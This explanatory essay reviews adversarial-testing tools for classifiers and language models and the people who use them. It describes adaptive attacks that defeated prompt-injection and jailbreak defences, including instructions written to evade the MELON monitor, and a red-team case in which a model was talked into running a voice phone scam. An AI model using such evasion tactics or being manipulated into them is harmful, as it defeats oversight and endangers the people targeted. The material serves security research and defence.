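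To compare two releases, a tester should run the same version of garak on both, with the same settings, and read a sample of the flagged and unflagged replies from each. Last year's saved score is a poor substitute for scanning the old release again, though the provider may have withdrawn that release.

### Twelve defences and an attacker who adapts

Even a careful comparison can mislead if the attacks are too weak. *The Attacker Moves Second*, mentioned earlier, tested 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. For most of them, the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

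Three of the defences added instructions to the prompt, for example by repeating the user's request after any untrusted text. Three trained the model on known attacks, four used a separate filter to detect attacks, and two relied on a check that was meant to stay hidden from the attacker.

The team chose the attacks most likely to work on each defence. The search attack worked much like TAP and used up to 800 queries. The reinforcement learning attack also updated the attacker model's weights based on its scores. The team used gradients on only one defence. Competition participants shared $20,000 in prizes.

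The table shows prompt injection results for 80 combinations of a user's task and an attacker's goal. The fixed attack used one standard template.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed | GPT-5 Mini, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
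| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

With no defence, GPT-5 Mini had a perfect score against the fixed attack, but the search succeeded on three-quarters of the combinations, typically after about 58 queries.

Results were similar for defences that trained the model. MetaSecAlign had reported an attack success rate of 2%, and the search raised it to 96%. Reinforcement learning reached 100% against Circuit Breakers, which aims to prevent jailbreaks.

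MELON, a defence against hidden instructions, runs the agent a second time with a request to summarise the material instead of the user's request. If the agent takes the same action both times, MELON flags the material as containing a hidden instruction. The search succeeded 76% of the time on a Llama model when the attacker model had no information about how MELON worked. With that information, the attacker model wrote instructions that applied only when the agent was not summarising, and the success rate rose to 95%.

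These attackers had advantages that an outsider might lack. In tests of the filters, for example, the search had access to the filter's level of confidence that a text was malicious. The team argues that a defence should withstand such an attacker before anyone calls it robust, but accepts that filters can still stop less skilled attackers.

The competition also shows the gap between success per attempt and success per goal. Fewer than 1% of submissions succeeded against Spotlighting on GPT-5 Mini. Yet on 29 scenarios that both people and the search attempted, at least one person succeeded in each, while the search succeeded in 69% of them.

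The pattern closely matches the earlier work on classifiers, in which Athalye, Tramèr and their colleagues broke defences that had passed standard attacks. Nicholas Carlini worked on all three papers. But for image classifiers, a program such as PGD, which needs little computation, could usually find adversarial examples better than a person could. No automated attack on language models is as dependable, so a low score is weaker evidence of robustness than it would be for a classifier. Many researchers who propose defences for language models also reuse old prompts instead of adapting their attacks, which *The Attacker Moves Second* calls "strictly worse" than the situation a decade ago.

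### What a clean scan supports

A scan with no hits shows only that these prompts, as judged by this detector, did not succeed on this version of the system. How much more a reader can conclude depends on the number of attempts. With garak's default of five replies, a prompt that works 2% of the time will produce no hits in about 90% of runs. Even a prompt that works 45% of the time has a 5% chance of failing five times in a row.

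A whole probe gives a tighter limit on the average. If 30 prompts get five replies each and none of the 150 replies is a failure, the average attack success rate for those prompts is probably below about 2%, assuming the detector missed nothing. But at a 2% success rate, an attacker who tries a prompt 100 times still has an 87% chance of at least one success.

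## Who the tools were built for and who uses them

Developers design a tool for a particular user, but the user they name, the person with the knowledge it requires and the person who runs it may be three different people. For example, Counterfit's developers named security professionals as its users, but attacking a new model also took some knowledge of that model's inputs and outputs.

### Whom the developers had in mind

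The table shows the intended users each tool's makers named and what a user needs. The quotations come from Papernot and colleagues for CleverHans, Nicolae and colleagues for ART, Morris and colleagues for TextAttack, Microsoft for Counterfit, Lopez Munoz and colleagues for PyRIT, and the *Augustus* repository. For promptfoo, they come from co-founder Ian Webster, whom OpenAI (2026) quoted when announcing that it was buying the company.

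| Tool | Named audience | What the user needs |
|---|---|---|
| CleverHans | "machine learning developers" and researchers who report accuracy under attack | Python, a model and prepared data |
| ART | "developers and researchers" | Python and a model to wrap |
| TextAttack | "researchers", and "anyone" for its training features | One command for a built-in model, or Python for a new kind of attack |
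| Counterfit | "security professionals" | Typed commands, and a Python wrapper for each new target |
| garak | Red teams that test language models | Access to a model, and a policy for interpreting the hits |
| PyRIT | "the red teamer persona", and responsible-AI engineers | Python, and often a second model to write or judge prompts |
| promptfoo | "developers" | A prompt or application to test |
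| Augustus | "security professionals" | One command and access to a model |

Responsible AI is the name many companies give to work on harms such as biased or offensive output.

The older libraries were built for developers as well as researchers. Papernot and colleagues expected developers to use CleverHans for adversarial training, and Nicolae and colleagues wanted developers to combine ART's defences in working applications. Some people may have used TextAttack for reasons unrelated to security, because the word changes that fool a classifier can also produce extra training examples. Morris and colleagues found that these examples made a small classifier more accurate when it had little training data.

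Microsoft intended both Counterfit and PyRIT for security staff, but the tools required different skills. Counterfit's users typed commands, whereas PyRIT is a library, like ART, and its users combine its parts in their own Python programs. Lopez Munoz and colleagues chose Python because they considered it easy to use and widely accessible, so they evidently expected red team members to write code.

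The Augustus repository contrasts Augustus with "research-oriented tools" and puts garak, a competitor, in that category. The advantages it lists concern running a scan: sending many prompts at once, staying within a service's rate limits and retrying failed requests. The two tools share many attacks, and Augustus includes GCG, PAIR and TAP, which were all first published by researchers.

### What organisations said they lacked

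To justify Counterfit, Microsoft again cited its finding that 25 of 28 organisations lacked the right tools to secure their machine learning systems. The figure comes from *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues, 2020). At each organisation, the team interviewed the developer in charge of building models and the person responsible for securing the infrastructure, who were sometimes the same person.

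The paper's introduction gives the result as 25 of 28, but its detailed findings give 22 of 25, because three government organisations did not answer the question satisfactorily. The shares are almost identical (89% and 88%), so the discrepancy hardly affects the conclusion.

The sample is a bigger limitation. Eighteen of the organisations had more than 1,000 employees, ten were in cybersecurity, and most were based in the United States or Europe. The team chose only organisations that had already invested heavily in machine learning, and none were startups. One might expect such organisations to be better prepared than most, which makes their answers more striking. But 28 interviews cannot show how common the problem was across industry.

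CleverHans and ART were already available when the organisations gave these answers, and Siva Kumar and colleagues mention both as partial solutions. Part of the problem was unfamiliarity, since only five organisations said they had a working knowledge of adversarial machine learning. Many security analysts assumed that software such as Google's TensorFlow already protected models against these attacks. Ten organisations used machine learning services run by companies such as Amazon, so they would usually not have had the model weights that CleverHans's gradient attacks required. Some of them expected the provider to handle security.

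The attacks in the libraries were also not the ones that worried organisations most. Siva Kumar and colleagues asked each to choose the attack that would affect it most:

| Attack | Organisations |
|---|---|
| Poisoning the training data | 10 |
| Stealing the model | 6 |
| Reconstructing training data from the model | 4 |
| Planting a backdoor in the model | 4 |
| Finding out whether a record was in the training data | 3 |
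| Adversarial examples | 2 |

The numbers add up to 29, although there were only 28 organisations, and the paper does not explain the difference. Even so, few organisations put adversarial examples first, although CleverHans, Foolbox and the first release of Counterfit focused mainly on them. Only six organisations were ready to assign staff to the problem, so even a perfect tool might have had few users.

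The study had some influence on Microsoft's later work. It proposed a catalogue of attacks based on MITRE's ATT&CK, and Microsoft and MITRE published one eight months later. It also suggested running attack tools automatically whenever developers changed their code, so that engineers would not have to learn an unfamiliar process. Such a tool would be more for developers than for security staff.

### Later studies of practitioners

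Later studies support the finding about knowledge. *Mental Models of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2021) is based on interviews with 15 practitioners. Thirteen mentioned a defence, and all of them named ordinary security measures such as passwords or encryption. Only eight also mentioned a defence specific to machine learning. Some practitioners did not distinguish machine learning security from ordinary security, which may help to explain why so few looked for a specialised attack library.

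*Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022) surveyed 139 practitioners about attacks and how much the attacks concerned them. It acknowledges that many situations studied in academic research seem artificial, but adds that even these are hard to defend against.

*Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) describes an interview study of 21 people by Mink and colleagues, which found that lack of contact with attacks on machine learning models and the related tools was a major obstacle to awareness. The paper's own survey found that people with a security background were more likely to worry about such attacks, while a machine learning background made no statistically significant difference. But the survey covered only 12 people, and the result for work experience in machine learning narrowly missed the usual threshold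 for significance, so the survey is weak evidence that the two professions differ.

### People who attack language models

A different group of users appeared with ChatGPT. For *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (2023), Inie, Stray and Derczynski interviewed 28 people in December 2022 and January 2023 about how and why they tried to make language models misbehave. The participants included penetration testers, professors, software engineers, an artist, a game designer and someone who managed inventory at a cannabis farm. Most did it in their own time, out of curiosity or for fun.

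Changing an image so that a classifier fails takes technical skill, but anyone who can write can try to persuade a chatbot. Participants in a study by Inie and colleagues used skills that no attack library had required. One wrote prompts in the style of a professor instructing a student, because he found that correct spelling and a formal tone improved the results. Another compared the activity to his earlier work in improvised comedy. The researchers sorted the methods into 12 strategies and 35 techniques. Some were technical, such as encoding a request, but many relied on persuasion, storytelling or role-play.

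Inie and colleagues cite a study by Yu and colleagues in which people without special training could jailbreak models, but those who rated their own knowledge of jailbreaking more highly tended to succeed more often. Several interviewees relied on intuition about what a model would do, and one described making "snap judgments" about which techniques would work.

They learned mostly from one another, through Twitter, Reddit, Discord and Slack. Someone would post a strange result, and others would copy the prompt and alter it. One participant thought the scene consisted of perhaps a dozen active people on Twitter. Professional red teams depended on the same sources. One red team member said that their team first tried an academic method, then went "back to square one" and did what Twitter users had been doing for months. The team had to work out which tools it needed "when the output is no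 longer a number, but text".

The study probably overstates the importance of online communities, because Inie and colleagues first recruited the people most active in them. They also set out to study manual attacks, so the interviews cannot show whether people would have preferred an automated tool.

The interviews suggest what such a tool could add. Most participants had no organised way to record their prompts and the replies, and several thought they should have one. PyRIT's memory now records both automatically. One participant described a grid of attack methods against characteristics such as race, gender and age, as a way to test every combination. garak's developers later planned something similar when they separated techniques from intents.

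### From security flaws to harmful content

Bullwinkel and colleagues write that Microsoft's AI Red Team concentrated on application security in 2021. As Microsoft added language models to its products, the team increasingly looked for harmful content too, using categories agreed with the company's Office of Responsible AI.

In one operation, the team tested whether a language model could run a telephone scam. They convinced the model that nobody would be harmed, gave it a list of persuasion tactics and connected it to speech-to-text and text-to-speech software. The resulting system could hold a spoken conversation with a victim. Nobody had to break into a computer or steal data, so a tester who looked only for ordinary security flaws could have missed the problem.

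The team also imitates ordinary users who run into harmful output by accident, another change from Counterfit, which was designed around an attacker. A penetration tester who is good at breaking into networks may not be especially good at judging how a chatbot should answer someone in distress.

Microsoft's two papers count operations differently. Lopez Munoz and colleagues say the team used PyRIT in more than 100 operations. Bullwinkel and colleagues report over 80 operations on more than 100 products between 2021 and October 2024. One operation can cover several products, so the PyRIT paper may have counted products as operations. Some of the 80 also took place before PyRIT existed, which makes the higher figure for PyRIT alone even harder to explain. Both papers still describe regular use by a professional team. This is better evidence of a real audience than the 1,500 stars PyRIT had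 on GitHub by July 2024, because people can star a project without using it.

### How far other red teams rely on automation

Microsoft may not be typical, because it developed PyRIT alongside its own operations. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who tested generative AI or did closely related work. Of the 15 in the main study, 11 had high hopes for automated tools but did not rely on the available ones, which they thought did not fit their practical needs.

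More than half of the participants had been doing this work for less than a year, and five of the 15 were university researchers, so established company teams might answer differently. Some participants were engineers who did red teaming as a second job, one was a product manager for an education company, and others worked for outside contractors. One participant, a risk management expert, compared red teaming to content moderation done in advance. Another worked from a fixed list of keywords and had little freedom to look for anything else. A tool that looks for unexpected failures would be of limited use to someone whose employer wants only the keywords checked.

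*From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) offers another reason for the low use of automation. It argues that AI red-teaming tools "exist largely as research code" and often lack regular maintenance or the capacity for large-scale tests. The paper is making a case for better tools, not surveying users, and its claim fits some tools better than others. Microsoft's team, for example, was already using PyRIT in its regular work. The paper also recommends connecting AI tools to the ones that ordinary red teams use, so that teams with little AI expertise can run them. Arsenal tried this in 2023. Augustus now does it on a smaller scale by letting testers route its traffic through Burp Suite, a program they already use to inspect web requests.

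### Developers and the sale of promptfoo

Application developers are a third audience, alongside researchers and security staff. According to The Next Web's *The open-source AI red-teaming tool used by Fortune 500 companies*, Ian Webster started promptfoo on nights and weekends while leading the language model engineering team at the chat service Discord. He had found that existing security scanners could not test for problems such as prompt injection.

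The Promptfoo software began as a way to compare outputs. Developers who already used it for ordinary tests could later add security tests. Webster now says that he and his co-founder started Promptfoo because developers needed a practical way to secure AI systems, and that may be true of the company.

The two kinds of test overlap. Webster's examples of failures include an assistant that promises customers something it cannot deliver and a homework tutor that offers political opinions. Both can happen without an attacker, and a developer would want to fix them before releasing the product. A security team that tests only finished applications would find them later, when they are harder to fix.

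OpenAI announced on 9 March 2026 that it had agreed to buy Promptfoo. It said that more than 25% of Fortune 500 companies trusted Promptfoo's tools, but did not say how many of them paid for the software or how often they used it. OpenAI planned to build the technology into Frontier, its platform for creating and running AI agents, and to keep developing the open-source version.

The sale still had to meet the usual closing conditions. Promptfoo's website now describes the company as part of OpenAI, which suggests that the sale closed. This is not conclusive, because The Next Web's headline also called the tool "part of OpenAI" when the companies had only announced the agreement.

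Gonzales (2026), in *OpenAI Evals Shutdown*, reported that OpenAI had scheduled its hosted testing service, Evals, to close on 30 November 2026, and advised developers on which tests to move first.

The purchase raises a question about independence, because promptfoo tests OpenAI's models as well as its competitors'. According to The Next Web, Promptfoo's website had listed teams at Anthropic and Google as users, and developers had adopted the tool on the understanding that no single AI company owned it. An owner could favour its own models without falsifying a result, for example by being slow to add an attack that works on them.

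This conflict of interest is not new. Microsoft sells the kind of products that PyRIT tests, Nvidia supports garak and publishes models, and OpenAI helped to create CleverHans. The open-source licence gives users some protection, since anyone can read the tests, add to them or maintain a separate copy. But OpenAI still decides which attacks its staff work on next. A company choosing between OpenAI's models and a competitor's could reduce the risk by also running a scanner with a different owner and reading the models' replies wherever the two scanners disagree.

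### How far the audience moved

The tools' stated audiences shifted only partly from researchers to security teams. TextAttack was written mainly for researchers, while Counterfit, PyRIT and Augustus were written for security staff. But developers were already among the intended users of CleverHans and ART, and they are the main audience for promptfoo. Microsoft was also trying out Counterfit during the development of AI systems to catch weaknesses before release.

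Researchers are still involved too. Stanford researchers worked with Microsoft to add GCG and TAP to PyRIT, a tool for professional red teams. The audience seems to have widened more than it has shifted from researchers to practitioners, but none of the practitioner studies counts the users of each tool, so they don't show which group is now the largest.

The change is clearer among the people who built the tools. The papers on CleverHans, ART and TextAttack have 44 authors in total, none of whom is among the PyRIT paper's 20 authors. Ram Shankar Siva Kumar contributed to the 2020 interview study, the Counterfit announcement and PyRIT, but he came to all three from security. Nicholas Carlini, one of CleverHans's authors, went on to study attacks on language models, including those in *The Attacker Moves Second*.

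About five months before he released garak, Leon Derczynski took part in the interviews with people who attacked chatbots by hand. Participants described DAN prompts and text encodings, and garak's first version included both. The interviews may have influenced that choice, but the same prompts were also circulating online, and he could have found them there.

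## Where the classifier toolkits stand now

A tool is superseded if the systems it targets are no longer used, its users have left, or another tool does the same job better. It can stop changing without being superseded. The formula for the fast gradient sign method hasn't changed since 2014, so a correct implementation may stay useful for years if it still works with current software.

### Releases, stars and downloads

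The table gives the latest version of each older tool. The dates come from Snyk's *cleverhans* page for CleverHans, PyUp for Foolbox, pepy.tech's *adversarial-robustness-toolbox* page for ART, and the download page for TextAttack from Morris and colleagues. For Counterfit, Ecosyste.ms gives only the date of the last code change, as of March 2025.

| Tool | Latest version | Date |
|---|---|---|
| CleverHans | 4.0.0 | July 2021 |
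| Foolbox | 3.3.4 | March 2024 |
| ART | 1.20.1 | July 2025 |
| TextAttack | 0.3.11 | August 2026 |
| Counterfit | 1.1.0 | Code last changed October 2023 |

Microsoft's Counterfit page still lists the version as 1.1.0 and Windows and macOS support as a work in progress, which is consistent with a long pause in development. The page has no notice that Microsoft has retired the tool.

CleverHans shows why stars on GitHub are a poor measure of use. In about a year, people starred it 188 times, but nobody changed the code, according to Ecosyste.ms' *CleverHans*. The maintainers still list Python 3.6 and PyTorch 1.7 as the versions they test with. Their laboratory now studies other subjects, and its latest research is on AI agents and computer worms, according to CleverHans Lab's *Our mission*.

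Downloads are somewhat better evidence. CleverHans had 1,707 in a month and ART had 27,716. But the ART figure includes downloads by automated tests, which may reinstall a library every time a programmer changes code. One project that ran its tests 50 times a day could account for 1,500 downloads a month. More than a third of ART's recent downloads were of older versions. Some of these may come from researchers who need the version used in an earlier paper to compare results with it.

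Foolbox's maintainers test it with PyTorch 1.10.1, though they expect newer versions to work. Maintenance matters even for old attacks. According to Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of Foolbox Native*, version 3.3.3 corrected the AdamPGD attack, which had not used Adam, the optimisation method in its name. The next release came about two years later, so a researcher who found a similar error today might wait a long time for a correction.

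ART has kept up better. Version 1.20.0 added support for recent YOLO models, which find and label several objects in one picture, and dropped support for two old machine learning frameworks, according to NewReleases' *github Trusted-AI/adversarial-robustness-toolbox 1.20.0*. But ART also has a security flaw. Debian's *CVE-2026-31229* reports that one component, in versions up to 1.20.1, can run an attacker's code when it loads a malicious model file, so it is worth checking for a fix before using that component to test a stranger's model.

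TextAttack looked inactive until recently. When Ecosyste.ms checked it in April 2025, its code had not changed since July 2024. The August 2026 version lists 21 attacks, up from 16 in the original paper. TextAttack can now reword a prompt, send each rewording to a language model and collect the replies. The example on its download page uses the language model as a classifier, with a prompt that asks it to label a film review positive or negative.

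CleverHans is the most clearly superseded of the toolkits. AutoAttack has replaced it as the standard test for image classifiers, and ART offers more attacks and works with newer software. AutoAttack has also replaced Foolbox as the standard test, but it uses a fixed limit on the size of the change to an image, so Foolbox still suits researchers who want to find the smallest change that fools the classifier. Neither ART nor TextAttack has an obvious full replacement.

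### Classifiers that still need testing

The targets have not gone either. A bank does not need a paragraph about each card payment, only a quick decision on whether to block it. These examples show why someone might attack a classifier, and what an ordinary attack from a library could overlook:

| Classifier | What an attacker might want | What the attack could overlook |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud detector | Approval for a payment with a stolen card | The thief can change the amount but not the age of the account |
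| Malware detector | To get a harmful program past it | The altered program must still run |
| Medical image classifier | An insurer's approval for unnecessary treatment | A doctor may also look at the scan |
| Classifier of military drone images | To pass off a vehicle as a building | The attacker can change the scene but probably not the image file |

Language models have also led to new classifiers to test. PromptGuard and similar filters label a text as safe or malicious before a language model acts on it. An attacker who rewords the text to fool the filter must keep its meaning, because the model still has to follow the instruction hidden in it. TextAttack's constraints on changes in meaning could therefore be useful again. One of its newer attacks, Bad Characters, uses invisible characters and letters that look alike, so a reader may see no change.

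### HEART and Dioptra

The Hardened Extension of the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (HEART) adapts ART for people who test models for the US Department of Defense. According to *DATAWorks*, IBM created it with the department's Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability programme, and its intended uses include drones and surveillance.

HEART includes only a selection of ART's methods. Its documentation lists additions, including guides, extra information for checking the quality of an assessment, and an app for people who write little code. HEART also follows MAITE, a set of shared conventions that lets testers use HEART with the programme's other tools.

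HEART's *How to Simulate Black Box Attacks* tests a six-label classifier on ten aerial images. The guide first runs ART's HopSkipJump, which has to start from an image that the classifier labels differently from the original. The settings allowed only one attempt to find a starting image, and for eight of the ten images the attack found none and returned the original unchanged. A beginner might conclude that the classifier was robust, although the attack on those eight images never got past the search for a starting image.

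The guide then draws simulated laser beams across the images. Accuracy on the ten images falls from 80% to 50%. The average L2 distance is 28.5, far larger than HopSkipJump typically needed on ImageNet. The beams are easy to see, but an attacker who can shine a laser at the scene may not care whether anyone notices. A real laser might not have the same effect as the simulated beams.

Dioptra, a free platform from NIST, lets testers combine a model, data, attacks and defences, usually through a web page. It saves the settings and results so that someone else can repeat the experiment. CleverHans asked authors to report such details themselves. Dioptra's attacks are plug-ins, and some of NIST's examples call ART. HEART and Dioptra are therefore new ways to use ART, not replacements for it, and some people who run ART's attacks may never work with the library directly.

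### Dreadnode's tests for classifiers

Microsoft built PyRIT for generative systems, so it did not replace Counterfit for testing classifiers. A closer replacement comes from Dreadnode, a security company that Counterfit's author, Will Pearce, later co-founded. Dreadnode's platform tests both classifiers and language models, and its *Release Notes* (2026) date the classifier tests to 23 July.

Dreadnode's *Traditional ML Red Teaming* describes the kinds of attack that Counterfit offered after its 2021 update: evasion, extraction (copying the model), membership inference (telling whether a record was in the training data) and model inversion. Dreadnode's inversion attacks reconstruct a typical input for each label, which may resemble a person's face if each label is a person.

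The guide's claim that testers never need the target's training data holds for sending queries, but its membership inference example requires a list of records known to have been in that data. Without one, a tester could not check the attack's guesses. The model's owner can easily supply such a list, but an outsider usually cannot.

To attack a classifier, the tester first has to describe it, as in Counterfit:

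| What the tool needs | Counterfit, for Husky AI | Dreadnode |
|---|---|---|
| Location of the model | A file on the same computer | A web address |
| Input | Data type and shape | A template for the request, with a gap for the input |
| Output | The name of each class | The number of classes, and where to find the answer in the reply |
| Connection to the model | A Python function that returns a score for every class | No function; the tool builds each request from the template |
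| Sample inputs | Stored with the target | Supplied to each attack |

Dreadnode has replaced Counterfit's wrapper code with a short list of settings. It also accepts a model that returns only a label, whereas Rehberger had to calculate a second score for Husky AI. But the model must be available over the web in a format the settings can describe. For a model on Amazon SageMaker, Dreadnode's *Traditional-ML Targets on Cloud* suggests putting a small program in front of it to convert the requests.

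A tester can also describe the target in ordinary language and let an AI agent fill in the settings and run the attack. In Dreadnode's example, the tester tells the agent that a fraud model takes 30 numbers and specifies where the probabilities appear in its reply. The tester still has to know the format of the data, which was the hard part for Rehberger too.

No listed setting for a target specifies which of those 30 numbers a thief could really change, so an attack might succeed by making an account look ten years older. Someone who understands the payments would have to check whether the altered transaction was possible.

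The evasion attacks include HopSkipJump, the Boundary Attack, ZOO and TextFooler, all published by 2019. Dreadnode wrote its own versions instead of relying on ART and TextAttack. This lets it show the altered input and the classifier's answer at successive steps, but it also brings back the problem of having different programs for the same attack. The July release, for example, corrected an error in the extraction tests. If the inputs were sorted by label, the tool could test the copied model on an unrepresentative sample, making its measure of the copy's accuracy unreliable.

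ART remains an optional engine for some extraction attacks, and Dreadnode says the findings are identical with or without it. A tester who wants to compare a result with a published ART figure should still use ART, because small differences in code have often affected results.

For a company testing a hosted classifier, Dreadnode does much of what Counterfit does, needs less set-up, and is updated regularly. Counterfit is still free, works on a model stored on the tester's computer, and may be enough for someone who only wants to learn how the attacks work.

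### Shared attacks on language models

Language model researchers are again making the original argument for shared code. *AdversariaLLM* (2025) describes existing attack programs, datasets and evaluation methods as fragmented and often buggy, which makes studies hard to compare.

The new toolbox contains 12 attacks and seven datasets, and works with open-weight models. It also has features that the older libraries did not need for ordinary classifiers. Some of the datasets test whether a model refuses harmless requests, because a chatbot that refused everything would have an attack success rate of zero but be useless. Similarly, an image defence can perform well under attack while ruining accuracy on ordinary pictures.

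*AdversariaLLM* also records how much computing each attack uses. Without that information, a reader could easily conclude that an attack that succeeds on 60% of requests is better than one that succeeds on 50%, even if the first needs 100 times as much computing.

The toolbox can reproduce a run exactly and evaluate the range of replies a model might give instead of a single one. A companion package, JudgeZoo, supplies the judges that decide whether an attack succeeded. CleverHans could check success by comparing labels, but researchers who run the same jailbreak now also need to use the same judge to compare results.

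### What passes between researchers and operators

The field has partly split by purpose. AdversariaLLM compares attacks and models under controlled conditions, while garak and PyRIT mainly help people find failures in a particular system. Someone testing a company's chatbot often cannot substitute an open-weight model, because a failure may depend on the chatbot's instructions or tools.

Attacks move easily from research into practice, as GCG and TAP did. In October 2026, Dreadnode added three jailbreak methods from that year, two more attacks on image classifiers, and a group of white-box attacks, including GCG. The white-box attacks need an open-weight model as a substitute for the target.

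Microsoft's red team publishes case studies, and AVID makes garak results public, so researchers can see failures that their own experiments may not cover.

The rules for comparing results have carried over less well. CleverHans's maintainers promised a new major version number whenever a correction changed a benchmark result. Dreadnode publishes changes every week, some of which affect scores. On 8 October it announced that empty replies now score zero. A week later it began to grade one kind of attack on agents by whether a success could be repeated rather than by the best score during the search. Both changes should make the results more accurate, but a company comparing its September and October scans could mistake their effect for an improvement in its system.
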